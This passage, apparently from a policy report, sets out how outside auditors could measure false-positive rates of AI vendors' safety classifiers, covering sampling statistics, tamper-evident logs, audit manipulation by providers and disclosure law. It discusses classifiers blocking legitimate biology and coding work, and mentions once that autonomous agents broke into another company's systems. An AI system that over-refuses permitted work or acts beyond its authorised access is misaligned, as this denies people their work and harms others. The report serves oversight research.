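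A panel on safety classifiers could copy this design. For example, participants could agree to let a program turn automatic fallback on or off at random, and researchers could compare how often people retry, give up or finish their work. Random assignment would separate the effect of the setting from the habits of the people who normally choose it.

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, built a paid panel for its Citizen Browser project. It aimed for 1,200 participants representative of the United States and gave them a custom browser that collected what Facebook and YouTube showed them. The software removed personal details before journalists analysed the data.

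In October 2020, Facebook told Congress that it had stopped recommending political groups. The Markup reported in January 2021 that members of the panel were still getting these recommendations, which Facebook later blamed on technical problems. A modest panel was enough to disprove Facebook's claim because a few clear examples showed that the recommendations had not stopped. A claim such as "less than 5% of sessions" is harder to check, since a panel will find triggers whether or not the claim is true.

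Donating chatbot logs also raises a greater privacy problem than either project faced. A list of recommended videos reveals something about the viewer, but chatbot logs can contain medical histories, passwords and an employer's source code. Volunteers would therefore probably be harder to recruit, and those who agreed might have less sensitive conversations than those who refused.

### Flaw reports and legal protection

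A reporting system designed for classifier errors could make complaints more useful. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs, and a coordinating body that passes reports to every company affected. Software security has had a similar system for decades, with public identifiers that let researchers and vendors refer to the same vulnerability.

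The form for a false positive could ask for the date, surface, model, response identifier, refusal category and active settings. The refusal category and active settings would have made issue 66657 easier to diagnose, and response identifiers would have made the Codex complaints easier to match across sites. A coordinating body could also remove duplicates and look for disproportionate reporting across vendors. It still could not calculate a trigger rate, because even perfect forms record only the events people choose to report.

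Some details would have to stay private. A report that a harmless question triggers a classifier is usually safe to publish, but a large set of nearly identical questions, some blocked and some not, could help people find the classifier's boundary. The coordinator could publish counts by category and send the exact wording only to the vendor.

Researchers who deliberately test classifiers risk lawsuits and the loss of their accounts, because their requests can look like misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) asks AI companies to commit to two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour would keep them from losing their accounts for the same work.

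Account suspension may be the more immediate danger for a study of false positives, because it could end the study before it produces a usable result.

Vendors reasonably object that malicious users could claim to be researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers, such as universities or trusted non-profit organisations, could decide who qualifies, so that the vendor doesn't have to believe every applicant or get to choose its own critics.

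US legal protections fit this work poorly. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. But the policy concerns research into security flaws, and a classifier that blocks a biology student may not count as one. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, so a company could still sue a researcher or close their account. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting researchers who test AI systems for bias and other harmful outputs from the law against bypassing digital locks.

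Protecting researchers should not change the system they are trying to measure. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets people who verify their identity do higher-risk security work, so a verified auditor may meet fewer blocks than an ordinary customer. A safe harbour for measuring trigger rates would have to leave the normal classifiers running on the auditor's account and suspend only the penalties for triggering them.

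## The statistics an auditor would need and how to check them

Probes, complaints and donated logs each cover a small part of a vendor's traffic, and only the vendor can count triggers across all of it. An auditor who wants an overall false-positive rate therefore needs the vendor's counts, a sample of the requests counted, and a way to check that both are genuine.

### A minimum table

The counts would fit in a table with one row for each combination of week, surface, category and customer type. The table doesn't need to contain any user's text.

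| What the vendor reports | What an auditor can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Total requests, sessions and active users | Trigger rates in any unit of count |
| Requests, sessions and users with at least one trigger | How far triggers cluster in a few sessions or people |
| Outcomes (blocked, rerouted or delayed) and replies from the fallback model | How often users got a weaker answer or none |
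| Category, such as biology or cybersecurity | Whether a low average conceals a near-total block on one subject |
| Surface | Whether users of one product meet more blocks than others |
| Customer type, such as consumer, business or vetted researcher | Which groups bear most of the blocks |
| Week | Seasonal changes in what people ask |
| Classifier version and the date of each change | Whether a new rate coincides with a new classifier |
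| Requests that no classifier checked | How much traffic the trigger rate leaves out |
| Appeals and reversals | A minimum number of errors that the vendor admits |

The vendor should supply overall totals as well as the rows. A session with one biology trigger and one cybersecurity trigger belongs in two rows, so an auditor who added up the rows would count it twice. If the classifier changes in the middle of a week, that week needs two sets of rows.

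Even this table doesn't contain a false-positive rate. Suppose a classifier checks 10 million requests in a week and triggers on 50,000, a trigger rate of 0.5%. The false-positive rate is about 0.5% if all 50,000 were benign, but only about 0.05% if 45,000 of them were harmful.

Appeals help only a little. If users appealed 600 of 50,000 triggers and the vendor reversed 540, at least 540 triggers, or about 1%, were mistakes. The auditor can't apply the 90% reversal rate to the other 49,400, because people mostly appeal when a block seems plainly wrong.

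### Getting the rate from two samples

To find out how many triggers were mistakes, somebody has to read some of the requests. The auditor draws one random sample from the requests that triggered the classifier and another from those that didn't. At least two reviewers then label each request as harmful or benign under a written policy the auditor fixed in advance.

The reviewers shouldn't know which sample a request came from, since knowing the classifier's verdict could sway them. The auditor can shuffle the two samples together and show reviewers only the material the classifier had before the reply began, because a reply that breaks off halfway would reveal the verdict.

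The counts below are hypothetical.

| | Triggered | Did not trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the week | 50,000 | 9,950,000 |
| Requests sampled | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Labelled benign | 800 | 9,998 |
| Labelled harmful | 200 | 2 |
| Estimated benign requests in the week | 40,000 | 9,948,010 |
| Estimated harmful requests in the week | 10,000 | 1,990 |

The last two rows scale each sample up to the size of its group. For example, 80% of the triggered sample was benign, and 80% of 50,000 is 40,000. The false-positive rate is then

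40,000 / (40,000 + 9,948,010) ≈ 0.40%

The false share of triggers is 80%, and the classifier caught 10,000 of an estimated 11,990 harmful requests, or 83%. The sample counts have to be scaled up because the auditor sampled triggered requests far more heavily than the rest. Without scaling, the auditor would divide 800 by all 10,798 benign requests in the two samples and report a false-positive rate of 7.4%, more than 18 times the scaled estimate.

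The estimate of the false-positive rate is much more precise than the estimate of missed harmful requests. The Wilson interval for the benign share of triggers is 77% to 82%, which puts the false-positive rate between 0.39% and 0.41%. But the estimate of missed harmful requests is based on just two cases. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 550 to 7,250, so the classifier may have caught anywhere from 58% to 95% of harmful requests. The false-positive rate would be almost the same at either extreme, because a few thousand requests barely change its denominator of nearly 10 million.

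An auditor who cares only about false positives can therefore spend most of the effort on triggered requests. Measuring what the classifier misses takes far more work. Even if the reviewers found no harmful requests among the 10,000, the upper bound from the rule of three would still be about 3,000 missed requests in the week. Lowering that bound to 1,000 would require reviewing about 30,000 unflagged requests and finding none harmful. At two minutes per request, that is about 1,000 hours for each reviewer who has to read them all, and long coding sessions would take more time.

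Sampling near the threshold finds more harmful cases but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the first stage of a two-stage classifier sent 500,000 of the unflagged requests for closer review, and the second stage let them through. The auditor samples 5,000 requests from this group and finds 18 harmful ones, then samples another 5,000 from the remaining 9.45 million and finds none. The first result implies between 1,100 and 2,800 missed requests. The second is compatible with up to 5,700 more, because the remaining group is so large. The auditor can be confident that the classifier missed at least 1,100 harmful requests, but the upper limit is no lower than before.

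### Reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers will also label some requests wrongly. Let *a* be the share of a sample that they label harmful, *Se* (sensitivity) the share of truly harmful requests that they label harmful, and *Sp* (specificity) the share of truly benign requests that they label benign. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening:

true harmful share = (*a* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

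If the reviewers have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, correcting for their errors lowers the estimated share of triggered requests that are harmful from the 20% they labelled to 0.15 / 0.85, or 17.6%. The estimated number of benign triggers rises from 40,000 to about 41,200, and the false-positive rate from 0.40% to 0.41%.

The 95% specificity can't apply to the unflagged sample, because reviewers would then have labelled about 500 of its benign requests harmful, and they labelled only two requests that way. Specificity should be much higher there because most unflagged requests are plainly harmless, such as those about recipes or spreadsheets. But tiny differences in specificity greatly change the estimate of missed harmful requests. If specificity is 99.99%, the reviewers probably labelled one benign request harmful, and the estimate falls from 1,990 to about 1,100. If it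 is 99.98%, the estimate falls to zero.

Measuring specificity that finely would take tens of thousands of requests already known to be benign. Having a senior panel re-examine every unflagged request that the reviewers labelled harmful is cheaper, since there will be very few. The panel won't catch harmful requests that the reviewers labelled benign, so the auditor still has to estimate sensitivity by mixing in requests whose labels experts have already agreed on. A language model could do some of the labelling at lower cost, but if the vendor trained its classifier on labels from a similar model, the classifier and the labelling model may make the same mistakes.

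### Reporting disagreement over dual-use requests

Careful reviewers can draw the line on dual-use requests in different places, so not every disagreement between them is a mistake. If the auditor settles every such case by majority vote and publishes one number, readers can't see how much that number depends on those votes.

Publishing a range is more informative. Suppose the reviewers agreed that 550 of the 1,000 triggered requests were benign and 160 were harmful. They disagreed about the other 290, all of them dual use, and a majority judged 250 of these benign and 40 harmful.

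| Treatment of the disputed requests | Benign triggers in the week | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All count as harmful | 27,500 | 0.28% |
| Majority vote | 40,000 | 0.40% |
| All count as benign | 42,000 | 0.42% |

The auditor should also report how often reviewers agreed in each category, and give separate results under the vendor's policy and from the user's point of view.

The definition of "harmful" has a much larger effect on the share of harmful requests caught. If 100 of the 10,000 sampled unflagged requests were dual use, about 99,500 dual-use requests got through during the week. Counting all dual-use requests as harmful would then lower the share caught from 83% to 18%. A vendor that deliberately allows a lot of dual-use work would appear to have a very poor classifier.

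### Misleading figures, deliberate or not

A vendor can mislead readers with correct counts. Suppose the 10 million requests came from 500,000 sessions, and 30,000 of these had at least one trigger. The trigger rate is 0.5% of requests but 6% of sessions. A vendor that reported the session rate one quarter and the request rate the next would appear to have cut its trigger rate by more than 90%.

Leaving out a surface can have a similar effect. If the chat app accounts for 4 million requests and 40,000 triggers, its trigger rate is 1%. Without it, the remaining 6 million requests have 10,000 triggers, a rate of 0.17%. The omission could be accidental, for example if engineers wrote the reporting software before the chat app existed and nobody added it later.

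A vendor could also lower its reported trigger rate by choosing a holiday week, when students ask fewer biology questions, or the last week before it introduced a stricter classifier. An auditor can prevent this by requiring counts for every week and choosing which weeks to sample.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose two rules in *Frontier AI Auditing* that would help here. The first is that auditors define their own measures rather than only confirm the company's. The second is that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A finding about a false-positive rate, for example, would lapse when the classifier is replaced by a new version.

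These checks don't help if the vendor treats the auditor's requests differently. A vendor may do this innocently, for example by exempting accounts it knows belong to researchers so that their work doesn't get them suspended, but it could also do it deliberately. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks, answer the matching ones with the advertised model and send everything else to a cheaper one. A vendor could use the same method to make its safety classifier less sensitive to test questions. Most of the exam questions that researchers have sent to Fable 5 are public and would be easy to recognise, although no evidence has emerged that Anthropic has done this.

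### Research on manipulated audits

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that auditors need to keep their test questions secret. In their model, an auditor checks whether a platform's answers are fair and whether they resemble those of a working system. A platform that knows what the auditor expects can always pass both checks, provided that answers satisfying both exist. They also note that regulators currently have to give platforms notice of an audit. A social media company could use the notice to install a more lenient content filter and restore the old one afterwards.

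They cite two cases involving Meta. Scientists found inconsistencies in data the company had shared with them, and a later study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm drew criticism because the algorithm had behaved differently before and during the study. Such discrepancies would have made the results unreliable whether or not anyone meant to deceive the researchers.

An overlapping team, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, published *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* in 2023 and has since revised it. The paper proves that when the platform controls the only interface the auditor can use, the auditor can't detect any manipulation that makes the platform pass, however many questions the auditor asks. Its solution is to compare the official answers with a source that the platform doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see.

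The two sources won't match perfectly even if the platform is honest, so the auditor needs to know how often they should disagree. Let *q* be the share of honest answers that disagree by chance, and *γ* the share of answers that the platform has manipulated. Then

expected share of disagreements = *γ* × (1 − *q*) + (1 − *γ*) × *q*

In the experiment on census data, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time, so *q* was 5.8%. In 127 comparisons, an honest platform would produce about 7 disagreements, while one that had manipulated a tenth of its answers would produce about 19. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the test detected manipulation 70% of the time.

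They also prove that the auditor must not take *q* from the platform. If a vendor could persuade an auditor that its logs normally lose 5% of triggers, it could delete 5% of them without raising suspicion. The auditor would have to estimate the normal loss from customers' own records.

**How much access an auditor needs.** In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured what auditors gain from access to a model's internal numbers, more queries, and more computing power. They simulated each audit by training a neural network to do the auditor's job, varying the amount of each resource.

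For one task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with five input numbers. The auditor had to estimate how far apart a classifier's average predictions were for two groups of people. With a reasonably large auditing network, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, whereas access to internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. They explain that the gap between the groups is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

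In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision while leaving the classifier about equally confident. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor on how often it would rate a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the auditor saw only the final decisions, its score stayed at about 0.50 regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. On average, seeing the raw score behind each decision added 0.08, seeing the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and seeing the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing.

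The result for group averages probably carries over to trigger rates, because a false-positive rate is also an average of yes-or-no outcomes. An auditor can estimate it from a labelled sample without seeing the classifier's weights, regardless of the classifier's size.

The result for manipulation is harder to apply. Final decisions alone were useless, which fits the proof about auditors with a single source, and this should hold for large classifiers too if the vendor chooses its false answers well. But the gains were measured on networks with five inputs and three small internal layers. A safety classifier processes thousands of words, and nobody knows which of its layers would expose a swapped answer. Goyal and colleagues warn that their curves do not represent all audits.

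Goyal and colleagues also gave their simulated auditor no independent source. An auditor of a safety classifier can get one by sending requests from ordinary accounts, which requires no access to the classifier's layers. A vendor that wanted to mislead would more likely alter its logs than fake individual answers. They mention logs as another kind of access their method could test, but did not test it.

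Their third task did involve large language models, with up to 72 billion parameters. With full access and the most data, the auditing network scored 0.99 at spotting the kind of lie it had trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. An automated detector trained on one form of manipulation could likewise miss another.

### Checking the vendor's records

No single check covers everything an auditor has to take on trust.

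| Check | What it proves | Main cost | Use on deployed AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching unannounced requests against the log | The vendor recorded those requests correctly | Test accounts, and the risk of losing them | Researchers have sent test requests, but none appear to have matched them against a vendor's log |
| Log commitment | Nobody has changed the log since a given moment | Engineering work, but little computing | No known use for classifier logs |
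| Review in a secure environment | How independent reviewers label the sample | Hundreds of hours of expert time | One short incident investigation at OpenAI |
| Trusted hardware | Which code and weights handled a request | Slower replies and a rebuilt service | No known use for proving a frontier vendor's classifier decisions |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The vendor did a calculation correctly | Very heavy computing | No known use on a frontier model |

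**Unannounced requests and log commitments** work best together. The procedure has four steps:

1. The auditor sends test requests from ordinary accounts and keeps the response identifiers and outcomes secret.
2. The vendor publishes a commitment to its log for that week.
3. The auditor reveals the identifiers and asks for the matching records.
4. The auditor draws the random samples for labelling from the same log.

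A commitment is a short string of characters calculated from the whole log. The vendor runs each record through a hash function, which turns it into a fixed-length code that changes completely if anyone alters the record. The vendor then combines the codes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until only one code, the commitment, is left. To prove that a record was in the log, the vendor supplies the record and the other codes needed to recalculate the commitment, about 24 for a log of 10 million records. Web browsers already rely on public logs built this way to expose fraudulent security certificates.

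The vendor should commit to its records before it sees the identifiers or can learn which requests the auditor will sample. If it saw the identifiers first, it could add any missing records, and if it knew the sample, it could correct or remove the embarrassing ones. The auditor should therefore choose the sample with random numbers that neither side could have predicted, such as the results of a public lottery held after the commitment.

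The auditor can use the test requests to check whether the log is complete. If the vendor leaves out a random share *d* of its triggers, and *k* of the auditor's requests triggered the classifier, the probability that at least one of those *k* is missing from the log is 1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ. With 30 triggers, the auditor has a 96% chance of catching a vendor that leaves out 10% of its triggers. If the vendor leaves out only 1%, the auditor needs about 300 triggers for a 95% chance. The auditor has to look up individual records, because 30 missing triggers would be too few to notice in a weekly total of 50,000.

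A vendor could still lower its reported trigger rate by adding millions of invented harmless requests to the log. The matching test wouldn't reveal them, because the log would still contain all of the auditor's own requests. To find them, the auditor could compare the total number of requests in the log with billing records, or pick some of the unflagged requests in the sample and ask customers to confirm that they sent them.

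**A secure environment** lets auditors read users' requests without taking copies away. They might work on the vendor's premises, or on a locked-down computer that records everything they open. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest automated summaries of material that is too sensitive to share, but a summary could omit the detail that makes a request harmful.

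On-site access can be very restricted. In 2026, after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the evaluation organisation METR sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, and the researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report. Auditors working on the same terms could label a sample, but they couldn't follow up an unexpected gap in the logs.

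Trusted hardware could prove that a particular version of the classifier, with a particular threshold, processed a request. The vendor wouldn't have to reveal the classifier, because the hardware certifies a hash of the software and weights. The proof doesn't show whether the classifier was right, and the auditor has to trust the chip's maker instead of the vendor.

When Cai and colleagues tested protected hardware, it barely reduced a busy server's total output, but users waited 9% longer for the first word when the server handled one request at a time, and 16% longer when it handled 64 at once. They see adoption by providers as the main obstacle. If a classifier reads the main model's activations, the vendor would have to run the main model in the protected hardware too. Otherwise, the vendor could give the classifier false activations.

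**Zero-knowledge proofs** use mathematics instead of special chips to show that a vendor carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the inputs or the weights. Cai and colleagues note that these proofs still require substantial computation for large language models. A more realistic use would be to prove that the vendor added up the committed log correctly, since counting takes far less computation than running a model.

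Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. Auditors could still do most of the checks above now, because committing to a log, matching test requests and labelling a sample all use existing technology.

### Protecting users in the published table

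Counts can reveal information about individuals when a row covers very few people. If one small laboratory is the only government customer using the API in a week, readers can infer from a row with three biology triggers what its staff were asking about. Vendors can withhold any count below a minimum, such as 10. They also have to withhold a second count in the same group, or a reader could recover the missing one by subtracting the published rows from the total.

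Differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee by adding random noise to every count. The noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, whose spread is set by

scale = Δ / *ε*

Here Δ is the most that one person can change the counts, and *ε* sets the strength of the protection. When *ε* is 1, no published result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's data as without it. Smaller values of *ε* protect people better but require more noise.

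Suppose the vendor counts at most 20 triggers per user each week across the whole table and sets *ε* to 1. The noise scale is then 20, and the noisy count falls within about 60 of the true count 95% of the time. An error of 60 is negligible for a total of 50,000, but it would make a row with 40 triggers useless. Protecting whole companies takes more noise: if one company can contribute 2,000 triggers, the margin grows to about 6,000, or 12% of the weekly total.

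The limit of 20 also biases the counts, because it removes triggers from the users who are blocked most often, such as biologists. The privacy protection weakens with each weekly table, which reveals a little more about the same users. A year of weekly tables, each with an *ε* of 1, has a total *ε* of 52, which guarantees very little privacy.

A dishonest vendor could also blame the noise for counts that don't match. It is safer to let the auditor check the exact counts in the secure environment and to add noise only to the published version.

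### What the 30-day retention rule allows

Labelling requires the text of the requests, and the 30-day rule in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* limits how long an auditor would have to read it. During those 30 days, Anthropic holds both the requests that triggered a classifier and those that didn't. An auditor could label samples of each, and Anthropic could compare an old classifier with a new one by running both on the same stored requests. But the schedule would be tight. If two reviewers each spend two minutes on each of the 11,000 requests in the earlier example, the work takes about 730 hours. Finishing within three weeks would take nine people, each reading for six hours each weekday.

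The rule also bars Anthropic employees from reading retained conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. An auditor would need the same access to a random sample of unflagged conversations. The policy doesn't describe such access, so Anthropic would probably have to change it and tell customers.

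An audit that starts late would have only part of the evidence. If a classifier flags a chat as violating the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, for both business customers and consumers. It normally deletes unflagged text from its business platforms within 30 days, so a later auditor could still look for mistaken triggers but not for harmful requests that the classifier missed. The surviving triggers might also be unrepresentative. A harmless biology question can trigger a classifier and be sent to a weaker model without violating the usage policy. If Anthropic deletes such cases after a month but keeps the clear violations, the later sample would contain too few mistakes.

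Some customers' text is never available to the vendor's staff. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the 30-day data retention rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models, and that Anthropic changed the policy in less than three months. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers are temporarily exempt from the rule, but the classifiers still check their traffic.

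Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will replace the exemption, leaves storage and human review to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems still search the data for signs of misuse, but any alerts go to the customer. OpenAI has a similar system, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), in which it sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share the content, for instance to appeal.

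The vendor can't tell an auditor which of these customers' triggers were mistakes, so the auditor should list these customers separately and give a range for the overall false-positive rate. Suppose they account for 15,000 of the 50,000 triggers in the earlier example, and 80% of the other 35,000 are false. Then between 28,000 and 43,000 triggers are false, and the false-positive rate is between 0.28% and 0.43%.

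Customers could narrow that range by labelling a random sample of their own triggers under the auditor's policy and sending only the totals. They have a reason to call their employees' requests harmless, so the auditor would need to check some of the labels inside the customers' systems.

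## Whether outside auditors should be given the statistics

Vendors already hold most of the counts an auditor would need, so the dispute is about who else should see them. Customers and researchers have good reasons to want access. Vendors also have reasons to withhold some of the data, but most of these apply much more to detailed public figures than to coarse, delayed or confidential ones.

### The case for access

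A vendor benefits from showing customers a low trigger rate and showing governments strict safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told customers that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. Three days later, when the government ordered it to restrict access, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* offered as evidence of strong safeguards that "many users have complained that they are overly broad". Both statements can be true, because blocking nearly all biology requests barely changes the average across all sessions. But Anthropic chose which fact to give each audience, and nobody outside the company could measure how broad the safeguards were.

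Outsiders can't supply that number themselves, because probes, complaints and donated logs each cover only a small part of the traffic.

Another argument for giving auditors the statistics is that customers pay for a model they may not receive. This argument is weaker for existing customers, who can count their own triggers from visible notices and the API's refusal records. Those don't help a hospital that is still deciding whether to buy and wants to know the rate at similar hospitals. Users also couldn't have counted how often Fable 5's original limit on frontier model development was triggered, because the limit was hidden.

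Researchers in blocked fields bear most of the burden. Even after the August update, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". An average trigger rate can hide this almost completely. Suppose biologists account for 1% of sessions and the classifier triggers in 60% of theirs but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 1.1%. If the vendor then halves the rate for everyone except biologists, the overall rate falls by nearly a quarter while the biologists' rate stays at 60%.

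Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals versions of Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards. This should remove much of the burden the standard safeguards place on them. Counts of accepted and rejected applicants, and of triggers before and after approval, would show how much the program helps.

### The objections

A table of trigger rates by category would give attackers little help in finding where a classifier is weak, because a trigger rate reveals little about how many harmful requests get through. Suppose 0.1% of the requests in a category are harmful and the trigger rate is 0.5%. An attacker who sees only the trigger rate can't tell whether the classifier catches 90% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 0.41%, or 10% with a false-positive rate of 0.49%.

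The share of harmful requests caught is much more sensitive than the trigger rate, since a low figure would point directly to a weak category. Trigger rates for very narrow categories are also risky to publish, because a rate of zero for one kind of laboratory work would suggest that the classifier doesn't cover it. An auditor could publish trigger and false-positive rates for broad categories, such as biology and cybersecurity, and keep the rest confidential.

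Delaying the statistics' release would add some protection. Anthropic changed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier 22 days after launch and its biology classifier after 59 days, so figures published three months late would have described versions that were no longer running. But they would have been little use to anyone choosing a model at the time.

Vendors can reply that attackers combine sources and can use a dated fall in triggers to decide when to try again. That is a fair point, but Anthropic itself announced the 85% fall in biology fallbacks on the day of the update, so it evidently considered the risk acceptable when the figure was favorable.

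**Business information.** Request totals reveal how fast a product is growing, so a vendor might offer rates without totals. Rates can still reveal more than they seem to. If a vendor reports trigger rates of 1% for its chat app, 0.17% for its other products and 0.5% overall, a competitor can work out the app's share of traffic:

(0.5 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) ≈ 40%

Vendors could keep their exact totals from competitors by publishing only the overall rate and the app's rate, or by rounding the figures heavily. Confidential access would let the auditor see the exact totals without revealing them to competitors. Vendors would still worry about auditors who later work for a competitor, but they take a similar risk with other outsiders. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers under controlled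 terms.

Withholding small counts and adding noise can protect individuals in small groups, but these methods remove the most detail about users in rare specialties, who may be blocked most often. An auditor with confidential access could study those groups and publish only a general finding. This would solve the problem for published tables, but the requests themselves would still raise a privacy problem, because someone has to read a sample of them to decide which triggers were mistakes. Some customers chose their contracts specifically so that no outsider would read their data.

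The staff time an audit needs depends on what it covers. If two reviewers spend two minutes each on 1,000 triggered requests, the labelling takes about 67 hours. That is enough for a good estimate of false positives, but estimating missed harmful requests takes many times longer. The vendor's engineers also have to extract the data, which may take them away from improving the classifier. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. An auditor who demanded new tables during that month could have made the safeguards worse. An annual or quarterly audit at a quieter time would be easier to justify than continuous access.

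The objection that disclosure could pressure vendors to loosen their safeguards is the hardest to answer by making the figures coarser, because even a single public number can become a target. In the invented example from the earlier explanation of error rates, widening the safety margin caught ten more harmful requests and blocked 1,497 more benign ones. A vendor that the public judges only by its false-positive rate would reject the wider margin, even if one of those ten requests came from someone trying to make a biological weapon.

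Vendors already face pressure to block too much, though. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for 19 days after the government learned of one way around the model's safeguards. Blocking thousands of harmless questions has never brought a comparable penalty. Publishing false positives could therefore correct an existing imbalance.

Vendors are right that the harms are not equal. A student who gets a weaker answer loses a little time, while a successful attack could kill people. In the example, the wider margin blocks about 150 benign requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Many people would accept that trade for weapons but not for minor hacking. To judge it, they need to know both the false positives and the share of harmful requests caught. Reporting the two together, the second in confidence if necessary, would also make it harder for a vendor to improve one by quietly worsening the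 other.

### What government testers have examined

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the British government's UK AISI have had unusually good access to Anthropic's classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both tested several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic gave them the classifiers' scores, its detailed content rules, and models with and without safeguards.

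That is close to what a study of false positives needs. A model without safeguards is the ideal control, and the scores would show how far a harmless question exceeded the threshold. But every weakness Anthropic lists from this work is a way to get past the classifiers, and Anthropic doesn't mention false positives.

The testing of Fable 5 had the same emphasis. Before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. On 30 June, the day before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced the stricter cybersecurity classifier and reported that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that the new version flagged more harmless coding requests, but gave no estimate from CAISI of how many more.

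Neither agency appears to have published a false-positive rate for a vendor's classifier. They may have measured one privately, but a verdict of "strong" doesn't show that they did, because a classifier that blocked every request would also be very strong by the same test.

In June, Anthropic committed to extending this access by giving "designated government partners" early access to models that advance national-security capabilities and to their safeguards, and by sharing new safeguards it builds after a serious jailbreak. Partners could test these independently, with Anthropic staff working alongside them. The tests could include harmless questions, but Anthropic didn't promise records of real traffic. Without those records, a government tester could probe the classifiers better but couldn't measure how often they trigger in real use.

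Such access also depends on the vendor's consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. The institute reported in December that it had since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so it had not lost all access. According to Tech Policy Press, CAISI also works through voluntary agreements.

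### What the law requires

No law in force clearly requires an AI vendor to publish the trigger rate of its safety classifiers.

| Law or code | Status in December 2026 | Closest requirement | Are trigger rates covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Published error rates for automated content moderation | Unsettled for chatbots, unlikely for most API use |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Reports on serious risks and the measures against them | Not specifically |
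| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Outside audits of catastrophic-risk controls | Not named, but auditors could probably ask for them |

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring companies to disclose such statistics. Article 15 requires online intermediaries, apart from small ones, to report each year on their content moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. The largest platforms report twice a year and break the accuracy figures down by language.

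The Act defines content moderation as action against illegal or rule-breaking material that users provide. A prompt could count as such material if the chatbot is an intermediary service, such as a host or a search engine. A reply fits the definition less easily, because the vendor's own model wrote it. A block inside the safety margin is also hard to fit under the definition, since the vendor knows the request probably breaks no rule.

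Parts of some chatbots may come under the Act anyway. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. That is above the 45 million threshold for the Act's strictest rules, and the European Commission began assessing whether they should apply. In January 2026 the Commission also opened an investigation into the chatbot Grok on X, a platform the Act already covers. Neither case depends on whether sending a question to a weaker model counts as moderation.

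The published error rates also suggest that a reporting duty has limits, although the evidence on their accuracy is indirect. The Act sets no formula, and some platforms have counted an automated decision as an error only if they later reversed it. In the earlier hypothetical, the vendor reversed 540 of 50,000 triggers after appeals, which would give an error rate of about 1% by that method, but reviewers who read a random sample found that 80% of triggers were false.

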